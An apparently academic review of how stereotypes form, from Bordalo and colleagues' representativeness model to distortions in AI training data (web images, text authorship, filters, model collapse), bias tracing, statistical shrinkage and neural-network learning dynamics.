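The T-shirt experiment was the last in a series of experiments, some of which failed. Across all four designs that used unordered traits such as colors and shapes, the 741 participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to mistake a less common trait for the most common one when the less common trait was representative. The effect was in the predicted direction in five of six samples, the exception being a laboratory sample at Stanford.

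Two designs with ordered traits gave weaker support. In one, participants saw chocolate and strawberry ice cream cones with one to five scoops. Bordalo and colleagues predicted that more people would overestimate the chocolate cones if only chocolate cones had five scoops. Online, the share who thought that the chocolate cones had more scoops on average rose from 34% to 67%. In a laboratory, it fell from 45% to 36%. The researchers suspected that the laboratory participants feared a trick question, so they added a decoy section about attitudes to risk. In that version, the share rose from 51% to 56%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other design, with rectangles of different heights, also worked online and failed in the laboratory. Over both designs and 402 participants, the effect was again 9.3 points, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.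 Because the researchers changed the designs in response to disappointing results, the pooled figures, which include the failures, are better evidence than any single success.

A later experiment may explain this overweighting. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues showed participants two groups of images and found that making a color rarer in one group led participants to recall it as more frequent in the other. The researchers attribute this to memories of one group interfering with recall of the other when a color occurs in both.

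### Beliefs about Democrats and Republicans

Real stereotypes are harder to test, because a researcher has to know both what a group is like and what people believe about it. Bordalo and colleagues found two sets of surveys that provide both. In one, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 questions about morality on a six-point scale. For each question, some respondents gave their own view, some guessed the view of a typical liberal, and some guessed the view of a typical conservative. The other was the American National Election Survey, in which more than 20,000 people between 1964 and 2012 stated their own positions on political issues and estimated those of the two parties. It provided ten issues, each rated on a seven-point scale and most included in many years.

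In 109 of the 111 comparisons from these sources, people overestimated the distance between the two sides, by 0.62 points on average. Part of the apparent exaggeration in the election survey could reflect a real difference, since respondents placed the parties, and a party may take more extreme positions than its average supporter. But the exaggeration was slightly larger in the morality data (0.66 points), where the question was about typical people.

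For groups that are not too different, the model implies a simple equation for what people believe about a group's average:

believed average = (1 + κ) × true average − κ × comparison group's true average

Here κ is a positive number that measures how strongly people exaggerate. The equation expresses an old idea in psychology, that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". If a group really has the higher average, people will believe it does but overstate the difference. The equation also predicts that beliefs about conservatives should depend on what liberals think, which would be odd if people simply knew each group's average.

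With conservatives' true average held constant, a one-point rise in liberals' true average was associated with a 0.58-point fall in the believed average for conservatives. The corresponding fall in the believed average for liberals was 0.25 points. The effect was statistically significant in five of six analyses. The directions of these effects fit the model better than their sizes did. If κ is 0.58, the effect of conservatives' own average should be 1.58, but it was 0.96. Some respondents may have been guessing, which would weaken the link between beliefs and the truth. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies the same equation to language models.

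Two of the morality questions show how representativeness affects people's estimates. Conservatives most often disagreed strongly that it can never be right to kill a human being, and this was also their most representative answer. People estimated the conservative average at 2.90, close to the actual 2.99. Another question asked how much it matters, in judging right and wrong, whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Dismissive answers set conservatives apart, but relatively few conservatives gave them. People estimated the conservative average at 3.15, well below the actual 4.21.

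Bordalo and colleagues also tested which rule best predicted beliefs across all the questions. In the morality data on conservatives, dropping only the least representative of the six possible answers worked best, with a mean squared error of 0.27. Using the true average as the prediction gave an error of 0.48, and rules that dropped the least common answers did worse still. Keeping only the most representative answer gave an error of 3.02, so people seem to neglect what is untypical of a group without reducing the group to a caricature. The model also predicted beliefs about liberals better than the true average did, in both the morality data and the election survey. But for conservatives in the election survey, the true average was more accurate than every version of the model.

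Other research has found much larger errors about party membership. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, report that people thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when 6% were. They also thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2% did. The belief about income may be a problem for the model. Bordalo and colleagues attribute the stereotype of the rich Republican to wealthy people being more common among Republicans than among Democrats. But Yglesias (2016), in *People wildly overestimate the number of gay Democrats and rich Republicans*, writes that rich people are much more likely to be Democrats. If so, representativeness should have made people underestimate the number of rich Republicans. The stereotype may date from a time when rich people were more likely to be Republicans, which a model based on current frequencies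 cannot capture.

### The accuracy debate

Some psychologists think this kind of research overemphasizes error. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), a summary of a book by the psychologist Lee Jussim, accepts that biases exist and can be powerful, but argues that they are usually weak and that people's perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, criticizes researchers for demonstrating a mental process that could lead to errors, then assuming without checking that people's beliefs are wrong.

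The T-shirt experiment alone would be open to that complaint, since it provides little evidence about beliefs outside the laboratory, but the political tests avoid it by comparing beliefs with what the groups actually thought. Bordalo and colleagues also accept much of the evidence for accuracy. In their model, stereotypes should be accurate when a group's distinctive traits are also common, and serious errors should appear mainly when those traits are rare. They present this as an advantage over theories that treat every stereotype as false, and over the economic theory of statistical discrimination, which traditionally assumes that employers hold correct beliefs about groups. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, places their model among newer theories that allow for mistaken beliefs.

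Part of the disagreement is about what counts as accurate. If people doubled every real difference between two groups, their beliefs would correlate perfectly with the truth but still be badly wrong about the size of the differences. The morality data show a similar pattern. The true averages of the two groups account for 83% of the variation in beliefs about conservatives and 92% of the variation in beliefs about liberals, yet people consistently overstated the difference between the groups. Someone who finds a difference between groups in training data could likewise be right about its direction but wrong about its size.

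### One linear map for both models

The exemplar pull and the exponent formula look unrelated, but Abbasi and colleagues write both in the same form:

v(p′) = A v(p) + B

A multiplies and B is added, as in the general form of the exemplar pull, but here they apply to v(p), where v is an invertible function. This function is the identity for the exemplar pull and the logarithm for the exponent formula.

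To see why, let λ be a trait's representativeness before the distortion and λ′ its value afterwards. Abbasi and colleagues assume that the comparison group's shares stay fixed. Dividing both sides of the exponent formula by the comparison group's share then gives λ′ = λ^(1+ρ) / Z, where Z is the formula's denominator. Taking logarithms gives

ln λ′ = (1 + ρ) ln λ − ln Z

For the commuters, the logarithms for walking, driving and cycling are 0, −0.29 and 0.69. At ρ = 1 they become −0.12, −0.69 and 1.27, which doubles the distance between driving and cycling from 0.98 to 1.96. The exponent formula stretches distances between traits, multiplying them by 1 + ρ, while the exemplar pull shrinks distances between people, multiplying them by 1 − α.

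The likeness is limited because the exemplar pull uses the same α and c wherever a member starts, while Z in the exponent formula depends on the group's own shares. Z is 1.125 for the commuters and would be 1 for a group identical to the comparison group. The added term is the same for every trait within a group, but an observer with a single ρ needs a different added term for each group, so no single linear map works for all groups.

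Holding the comparison group fixed also departs from the original model, in which observers distort the shares in both groups. At ρ = 1, an observer who distorts both would believe that only about 5% of the comparison group cycle, instead of 10%. Cycling would then seem 7.7 times as common among the commuters as in the comparison group, up from 3.6 times when only the commuters' shares are distorted.

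The shared equation also obscures a difference in what p stands for. In the exemplar pull, p is a person, and the formula gives every member of the group a new position. In the exponent formula, p is the share of a group with some trait, and the formula doesn't identify the individuals whose records are wrong. If the records of 100 commuters show 36 cyclists instead of 20, at least 16 people may have false records, or every record may be true and whoever collected the data sampled too many cyclists. Abbasi and colleagues expect the two distortions to arise in different ways. Their example for representativeness is police officers who hold a racial stereotype about criminals and therefore observe, and record, more of the crimes that minorities commit. They think a pull toward an exemplar is more likely when designers choose features and leave out those that distinguish a group's members from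 one another.

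## How the distortion enters the data

Large models learn mostly from text and images that people put online for reasons other than describing people, unlike the data that police officers and feature designers produce. Whoever made this material chose whom to photograph, whom to write about and which words to use. Developers then filter what they collect, and some add text generated by other models. Any of these steps can make a group look more uniform or more distinctive than it is.

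### Who gets photographed and written about

Online photos of nurses show only the nurses whom someone chose to photograph. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested whether such choices together misrepresent women and men. They downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbor". Three paid coders classified the gender of each face, and the researchers scored each category from −1 (all female) to 1 (all male). For text, they used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News and calculated whether each category lay closer to words like "she" or to words like "he".

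The image and text scores were correlated (0.5), but the image scores were more extreme for both female and male categories. For 685 occupations that also appear in US labor statistics, the average score was 0.15 in images (57.5% male), 0.08 in the workforce (54% male) and about 0 in text. Images differ from text partly because a sentence about a doctor can leave out gender, while a photograph of a doctor usually shows it.

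The pictures exaggerate the differences between women and men. They may also homogenize women somewhat. If pictures of women cluster in the occupations that people already associate with women, women will look more alike in what they do.

The finding that text is nearly neutral depends on the measure. Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled the text scores so that the most female category got −1 and the most male got 1, so a score of 0 doesn't mean equal numbers of mentions. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) instead counted gendered words in sentences that mention an occupation. They used Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the language model OLMo. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of 220 occupations, and women were underrepresented compared with the actual workforce. Thaler and colleagues also cite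 a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

Search engines can pass such patterns back to the people who post pictures. In an experiment with 423 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues had some participants search for occupations in Google Images and others in Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as guitars. The image group then rated occupations as more strongly male or female than either other group did, by 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. The difference was small, but Guilbeault told Stanford University (2024) that search results also adapt to what users click on and upload, so the effect could reinforce itself.

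A second study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), examined age, whose true value researchers can often look up. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and the film database IMDb, women consistently appeared younger than men. The gap also existed in celebrities' real ages, which some of these collections included. Women were 6.5 years younger on average in the IMDb images and 3.3 years younger in the Wikipedia ones.

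US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. The census has no age figures by both gender and occupation, so the researchers compared industries. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but men were older in Google's images.

The "kernel of truth" equation of Bordalo and colleagues can't account for this reversal, because it always preserves the direction of a true difference. A pull toward an exemplar can reverse that direction. For example, if pictures of women cluster around an actress in her twenties, the average age of the women pictured falls, whatever the true average is. In the celebrity collections, the most common age for women was in the twenties. Guilbeault and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suggest that the entertainment industry's norms may influence how people depict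 other occupations.

The same association appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, the categories most associated with men were also those most associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87), and eight other language models gave similar results. The researchers then had ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants. It made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, especially older men, but it rated young women above young men.

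In another search experiment, participants who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation guessed lower ages for people in that occupation than participants who uploaded a picture of a man, by 5.5 years on average. Participants picked their own pictures, however, so some of this gap may reflect what they already believed. Control participants, who had seen no pictures of occupations, guessed ages 2.2 years lower for occupations they thought of as female. Searching for pictures widened that 2.2-year gap by about 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

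### Text about a group and text from it

Web pages rarely state their authors' race, gender or disability. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that this limits what a language model can learn about a group. The model can connect the group's name only with text in which the name appears, and outsiders may have written much of that text. For example, a model can learn about accountants from a blind accountant's tax blog, but it can't learn about blind people from the blog unless the accountant mentions being blind.

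Outsiders can write most of the text about a small group even if they seldom mention it. Suppose members write 2% of all texts and name their group in 5% of them, while outsiders name it in 0.2% of theirs. Out of 100,000 texts, members write 100 that name the group and outsiders write 196. Outsiders therefore write about two-thirds of the texts that name the group, although members are 25 times as likely to name it.

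Apart from the effect of group size, Wang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for groups that outsiders mention more than members do. These groups include White people, who seldom remark on their own race because they regard it as the norm, as well as non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom others often discuss. Their comparison of language models with human participants gave this expectation some support.

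Training data probably both homogenizes protected groups and exaggerates their distinguishing traits. The out-group homogeneity effect, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own, would make outsiders' accounts less varied. But this effect is small on average, and writers' choice of subject may matter more. Both members and outsiders tend to name a group when it is relevant to their subject, so text that names blind people will contain a lot about blindness and little about other subjects, such as tax.

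The mix of authors can also affect groups that nobody names. Guilbeault and colleagues point to studies suggesting that men are overrepresented among Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors, and ask whether this contributes to the link between women and youth.

### Features that designers leave out

When designers leave out a feature, the data lack whatever it would have shown about how people differ. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that such omissions make members of a group look more alike. They did not test this, but the arithmetic partly supports it.

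If the employer drops the interview and keeps only the test, the four applicants' scores are 60, 70, 80 and 90. The two who were 50 points apart are now 30 apart, and the group's spread falls from 18 to 10. The squared distance between two applicants is the sum of their squared differences on each feature, so removing a feature can shrink the distance but never increase it.

Omitting a feature can also shrink the distances between other people, so it singles out a group only if the group's members differ on that feature more than other people do. Suppose everyone in the comparison group scored 60 in the interview. Dropping the interview then changes none of the distances between them. The gap between the two groups' centroids stays at 10 points while the four applicants' spread shrinks, so their group looks more uniform and, relative to that spread, more distinctive.

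Dropping the test instead would cut the applicants' spread to 15 and eliminate the gap, because both groups average 60 in the interview. Omitting a feature can therefore hide a real difference between groups or make one stand out. Unlike a partial pull, an omission can't be reversed, because it is equivalent to a pull of α = 1 on the missing feature for everybody.

The same thing happens when designers use broad categories. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, sorted the people in LAION-400M, an enormous collection of captioned web images, into seven racial and ethnic groups. One group, "Southeast Asian", does not distinguish Thai people from Filipino people. Guilbeault and colleagues, in their study of online images, let coders classify a face as non-binary but excluded the 2% of judgments that did so. Both teams were looking for stereotypes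 in the data, but their categories still removed some of the variety within groups.

### Labels and records that follow expectations

Police records leave out offenses that officers never saw. If officers watch one group more closely, as in Abbasi and colleagues' example of distortion by representativeness, they will record a larger share of its offenses, and the group will look more criminal by comparison.

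Records of this kind can perpetuate an error. Suppose two groups offend at the same rate, but the police start out recording 20% more crime per person in one of them. If they then watch each group in proportion to last year's records, and record crime in proportion to how closely they watch, the gap will stay at 20%. If the group with more recorded crime actually offends 10% more, the gap will grow every year, and after five years its recorded crime per person will be nearly twice the other group's.

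The exponent formula could not have created the gap between equal groups, because it leaves beliefs unchanged when groups don't differ. Something else has to start the gap, such as an older stereotype or a different policing policy. But once the gap is in the records, an officer or a model that treats them as the truth can exaggerate it.

Image captions also link some groups with crime more often than others. Girrbach and colleagues used software to detect nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M and label their apparent gender and race, then searched for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with the dataset as a whole, such captions were about three times as common for people who looked Middle Eastern, about one and a half times as common for people who looked Black, and 22% less common for people who looked White or East Asian. Men appeared with these words 57%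 more often than expected.

The counts don't distinguish biased descriptions from biased selection. A caption may accurately describe a photograph of an arrest even if news sites publish more such photographs of some groups than of others. In either case, a model trained on the captions will learn to treat crime as highly representative of Middle Eastern people.

Girrbach and colleagues also listed the topics most strongly associated with each group, which included weapons for Middle Eastern men and flowers for White women. This part of the study needs more caution because it in effect ranked the topics by representativeness, with everyone as the comparison group. Such a ranking will always produce topics that set a group apart, even if the data contain no distortion.

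The labels depend on what observers expect people to look like. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on people's race, with a score of 0.65 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The software's labels matched theirs about as well, at 0.64. When a person was mostly hidden from view, the software sometimes assigned a gender based on their clothes. To train the race classifier, the researchers kept only images to which three other models gave the same label. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably excludes many people who don't look typical of their group, leaving examples that vary less than the group does. Researchers who rely on such labels may underestimate how varied the group is.

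### Filters on web text

Developers also discard much of the text they collect, including spam, duplicates and pages that score badly for quality. They often score a page by how well a language model trained on reference text, such as Wikipedia, predicts it. This favors people who write like the reference text.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. On a set of reasoning problems, the AAVE versions were harder for all nine language models to predict. The average difference was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, which means that perplexity, the usual measure of unpredictability, was about 1.75 times as high for AAVE. Yang did not test filters, but if the same is true of web pages, a filter with a fixed perplexity cutoff would reject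 more AAVE than standard English with the same content.

Such a filter would also increase outsiders' share of the text about a group. In the earlier example, outsiders wrote two-thirds of the texts that named the group. If a filter removes half of the members' texts and none of the outsiders', that share rises to 80%. The members' texts that remain are also the ones written most like everyone else's. The group's writing would look more uniform but closer to the majority's, so the filter would homogenize the group without exaggerating its differences.

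Yang looked for the same gap at other stages, including tokenization, in which a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. AAVE needed slightly more tokens than Standard American English, by an average of 0.07 per word, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. When Yang made the models read text one character at a time, the gap in accuracy between AAVE and standard English did not consistently shrink. How a tokenizer splits text at the time of use is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, although the models had all learned with their original tokenizers.

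Yang also calculated how each text would change a model's parameters if the model trained on it. Two versions of the same problem, one in AAVE and one in standard English, led to changes with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of a text's characters at random had about the same effect as switching to AAVE. The unrelated problems came from one benchmark and may share stock phrases, which would raise their score. Since Yang didn't train any models, the study can't establish when the disadvantage first arises.

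Developers sometimes select text with reward models, which score how good an answer is. Eight of the ten reward models that Yang tested scored the two dialects significantly differently, but which dialect scored higher depended on the topic, so a filter built on these models could favor either one.

A filter may do more damage if its reference text is incomplete. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organizations, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their data and so judge artificial records by comparing them with their own. They proved that this selection removes cases that are rare locally, even if they matter elsewhere, and speeds up the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on the results. A hospital with few elderly patients, for instance, might discard realistic records of elderly people because they look unlike its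 own. Combining reference information from several organizations, without sharing the raw data, reduced the loss. The study was not about protected groups, but members of a small group are more likely to be rare cases in any one collection.

### Models trained on model output

As model-generated text makes up more of the web, more of it ends up in the training data for new models. Researchers call the loss of rare cases over repeated rounds of such training "model collapse." In the geometric model, if each round moved a group's members 10% of the way toward a shared point, five rounds would reduce their spread by 41%.

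In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how repeated training on model-generated text affects stereotypes about gender and work. They first trained a small language model (half a billion parameters) on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies, which became the training data for the next round. In some runs it was prompted with the opening words of real biographies, and in others with three real examples. The researchers either kept training the same model or started each round with a fresh copy.

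After each round, the model had to identify the professions of people in real biographies. For each profession, the researchers took the difference between the model's success rates for men and women. They then squared these differences and averaged them to get a score, which is higher when the gaps are larger.

| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, three examples | Fresh copy, real openings | Fresh copy, three examples |
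|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in all four versions after one round. With repeated training on real openings, the model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors, and relatively worse at recognizing male nurses and female professors. One would expect this if the generated biographies had lost some of the less typical members of each profession.

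Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. The first round supports this, since scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than two points. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. In the version where the gap returned almost to its starting point, the model's MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the score expected from guessing, so the small gap is hardly a recovery. The researchers also cite falling perplexity as evidence that the models were still improving, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and generated text may be easier to predict.

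Another test checked whether the model prefers stereotypical sentences. After five rounds, this preference had grown in two versions and weakened in the other two. The study covers only gender in one small model, so it provides little basis for predicting how larger models would treat racial minorities or disabled people.

### Tracing a bias back to documents

If stereotypes in the data cause stereotypes in a model, removing the right documents should weaken the model's stereotypes. Brunet and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They used GloVe, which learns word embeddings from a table of how often words occur near each other. Deleting a document changes the table in a known way, so they could estimate how the deletion would affect a bias score without retraining the model. The score measured, for example, whether words about science lay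 closer to male words than words about the arts did. When they deleted the documents with the largest estimated effects and retrained, the bias changed in the predicted direction. This is strong evidence that particular documents can cause a distortion, at least in simple embeddings.

Retraining a large model many times would be very expensive, so later studies have mostly compared data statistics with the behavior of finished models. Girrbach and colleagues did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, they calculated the share of LAION-400M images with that word in the caption that showed women, counting only images that showed a single gender. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight line fitted to the first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending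 on the test images, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data. For race, too few captions concerned people who weren't White to give a clear result.

Thaler and colleagues likewise found that the share of women in an occupation in Dolma correlated strongly with their share in text generated by OLMo's base version, which was trained only on Dolma. One would expect these correlations if the data cause the bias, but they don't identify which documents matter. Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female in almost any large collection of text, so a different collection might have predicted the models' behavior nearly as well.

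Counts of gendered words in training data can also fail to predict a model's bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high as in the base version. After two more stages, they were 3.1 times as high. Yet the fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the occupations in the study with men. The base version received a differently worded prompt, which may explain some of the first increase but not the later one.

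Researchers can also rarely trace a model's habit to a single training example. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary preferences rather than stereotypes. For instance, when they asked a version of OLMo 3 for a random popular butterfly, it chose the monarch all 30 times. They searched more than two million fine-tuning examples for the sources of 1,590 such preferences and could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. Preferences that persisted when the researchers put the question in a different everyday setting were more likely to have formed before fine-tuning, when the model learned from a much larger body of text.

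Methods like those of Brunet and colleagues are starting to work at a larger scale. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the entire 160-billion-token training collection of an eight-billion-parameter model to estimate which documents influenced its answers to factual questions. The most influential documents were often not the ones that stated the relevant fact, although the two overlapped more in larger models. If the same is true of stereotypes, searching a collection for openly stereotyped sentences could miss many of the documents responsible.

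## What the learning algorithm adds

A model can treat members of a group as more alike than they are even if its training data contains no stereotypes. Sometimes this makes estimates more accurate on average, and statisticians recommend it. In other cases it results from too few examples, stopping training early, or the way the model turns probabilities into answers.

### Shrinkage toward the group average

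Suppose an applicant scores 80 on a test, and the applicant's group averages 50. Part of any score is luck, such as an easy set of questions. If real differences in ability account for 60% of the variation in the group's scores and luck for the rest, the test has a reliability of 0.6. A score far above average probably owes something to good luck, so the best estimate of the applicant's ability lies between the score and the group's average:

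0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68

In a group that averages 60, the same score gives an estimate of 72. This is shrinkage, which moves an individual's estimate toward the group average because the evidence about the individual is weak. It is also the geometric pull, with α = 0.4 and c at the group's centroid. The pull strength is 1 minus the test's reliability, so a less reliable test produces a stronger pull.

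The economist Edmund Phelps built a theory of statistical discrimination on this calculation in 1972. In his model, as Onuchic describes it, an employer pays each worker their estimated productivity:

estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group average, where r = V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of true productivity within the group, N is the variance of the luck in the scores, and r is the reliability. If V is 150 and N is 100, r is 0.6. An employer who uses the raw scores as estimates has an average squared error of 100, while one who shrinks them has an average squared error of 60. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, no other rule based on the score and the group has a lower average squared error. But the shrunken estimates have a variance of only 90, compared with 150 for true productivity, so they make the group look more uniform than it is.

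The guess is best only if the employer has the right figures for the group. An employer who wrongly thinks the first group averages 40 will estimate the applicant's ability at 64 instead of 68. Someone who exaggerates the difference between two groups, like the observers in Bordalo and colleagues' model, will therefore carry part of the exaggeration into their estimate of every member.

Shrinkage is unfair to some people even when the figures are right. Members of the first group whose true ability is 80 get an average estimate of 68, 4 points lower than equally able members of the second group. The most able people in the lower-scoring group are underestimated the most, and their only remedy is to supply more evidence.

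Groups with identical abilities can also fare differently if a test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both groups average 50, but the test's reliability is 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A score of 80 leads to an estimate of 68 in the first group and 74 in the second, while a score of 20 leads to 32 and 26. High scorers in the first group are therefore paid less than those in the second, and low scorers are paid more, but both groups earn the same on average. For this reason, Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain argued in 1977 that Phelps's model does not describe economic discrimination.

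As Onuchic explains, the averages stay equal only if pay rises in proportion to the estimate. If true ability has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and the employer hires only people with an estimate above 65, it will hire 4.7% of the group with the more reliable test and 2.6% of the other. Stronger shrinkage leaves fewer people in the second group with very high estimates.

More evidence weakens the pull. Averaging four tests instead of using one raises the reliability in the first example from 0.6 to 0.86 and lowers α from 0.4 to 0.14. But earlier estimates can affect who gets the chance to supply evidence. Onuchic describes a model in which an employer gives a job to one of two workers who seem almost equally good. In a job such as night watchman, where mostly failures get noticed, the employer keeps the slightly favored worker until something goes wrong and may never learn anything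 about the other. In a job such as scientific research, where successes get noticed, the other worker's small initial disadvantage soon disappears.

How employers treat a group can also partly determine the group average. In a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, workers decide whether to get training, and employers see only an imperfect sign of who trained. If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, members have less reason to train, and the expectation comes true. An employer's figures can then be accurate even though the two groups began with the same potential.

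### Rare names

A language model's training text also provides weak evidence about words that seldom occur in it. First names are useful for studying this because they often signal a person's gender or race, and some are much rarer than others.

A modern language model calculates a new embedding for a name in each sentence, so the same name can have different embeddings in a story about a chef and a story about a judge. In 2021, Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan found that these embeddings are closer together for rare names than for common ones. The embedding of a person with a rare name therefore reflects less of what the text says about that person. If a group has many rare names, the model may represent its members as more alike.

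Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, note that Wolfe and Caliskan also found more negative associations for rare names. To see whether such differences persist after further training, they put the 200 most common and 200 least common names in US birth records into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. After fine-tuning on such questions, three older models (GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa) were about equally accurate with both sets of names, but their answers were still 1% to 2% less consistent across rare names than across common ones. The effect is small, and it concerns the models' answers rather than the variety of their embeddings.

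Tokenizers also keep some names whole and split others. A tokenizer might keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", so that the model has to combine pieces it also uses in other words. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

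Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, about 47% of those associated with White people had their own token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of those associated with Black people. The share was 50% for men's names and 26% for women's. It was highest for White men's names, at 65%, and lowest for Black women's names, at 12%. Name length and rarity in the Florida voter register explained only part of these gaps. After adjusting for both, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the odds of having a token were still 58% lower for names associated with Black people than for those associated with White people. But a name's frequency among Florida voters may differ from its frequency in the text used to build a tokenizer, so rarity could explain more of the gap than the adjustment suggests.

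Nayeem and Rafiei then compared 200 pairs of names, one with its own token and one split into two or three. The names in each pair had similar frequency, length, and associations with race and gender. In the middle layers of three models, adjectives that suggest promise, competence or trustworthiness were on average two to three percentage points more probable for the single-token names than for the split names. Adjectives that suggest illness were also more probable for single-token names when the prompt concerned a medical assessment, so the difference isn't simply favoritism. By the final layer, the gaps for competence and illness had reversed. They don't claim that tokenization causes these differences, since names with their own tokens may also have appeared more often in training. The study measures associations and doesn't directly show that splitting a name makes people look more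 alike.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

A model can also homogenize a group temporarily because it learns some distinctions sooner than others. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out this order for a simple neural network with two layers of adjustable connections. The network learns to predict the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

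The network first separates animals from plants, and later separates the canary from the salmon. In between, it treats both animals as the average animal. Since one of the two can fly, the salmon's predicted value for "can fly" is about one half, although no training example showed a fish that can fly. The prediction falls to zero once the network learns the finer distinction. In the geometric model, the pull toward the centroid of the animals starts at α = 1 and ends at α = 0.

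The order depends on how strongly each distinction runs through the data. If s is the strength of a pattern, the time to learn it is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the speed of learning and ε is the small value from which the network's connections start. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long. In a network with a single layer of connections, the learning time hardly depends on strength, and Saxe and colleagues proved that such a network never passes through a flying-salmon stage.

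Some distinctions are too weak for the network to learn at all if the data are noisy. Saxe and colleagues calculated a threshold for a category of K items that tend to share M features, in a collection of N items and F features. The network learns the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KM / √(NF) > 1

where p is how often the shared features occur within the category and q is how often features occur otherwise. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 features, which scores 1.26. A category of 30 items that share 30 features scores only 0.71, so its members remain indistinguishable from the rest. Collecting four times as many items of the same kinds would double the score and bring the smaller category over the threshold.

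Saxe and colleagues used plants and animals as their examples, but the same reasoning suggests that a network may learn what distinguishes women from men well before it learns what distinguishes subgroups of women. The network would then represent the subgroups as too similar if training stopped early, or however long it trained if the subgroups fell below the threshold.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, further delays learning about small groups. It repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the model's average error. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, points out that a small group contributes little to this average, so the model's errors on that group have little influence on training.

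*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "stereotypical predictor" for a model trained only on the majority. It illustrates the problem with a model that has one adjustable number. If the majority's error is smallest at 0, the minority's is smallest at 10, and the minority has 1% of the majority's weight, then the total error is smallest at about 0.1, so even a fully trained model serves the minority poorly.

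A model with many parameters can work well for both groups, but it may need a lot of training to do so. Bachoc and colleagues proved that, if the minority is small and varies little, the stereotypical predictor lies very close to a model that takes everyone into account. In one image-recognition test, their parameters differed by only 0.6%, but moving from one to the other took 469 passes through the training data.

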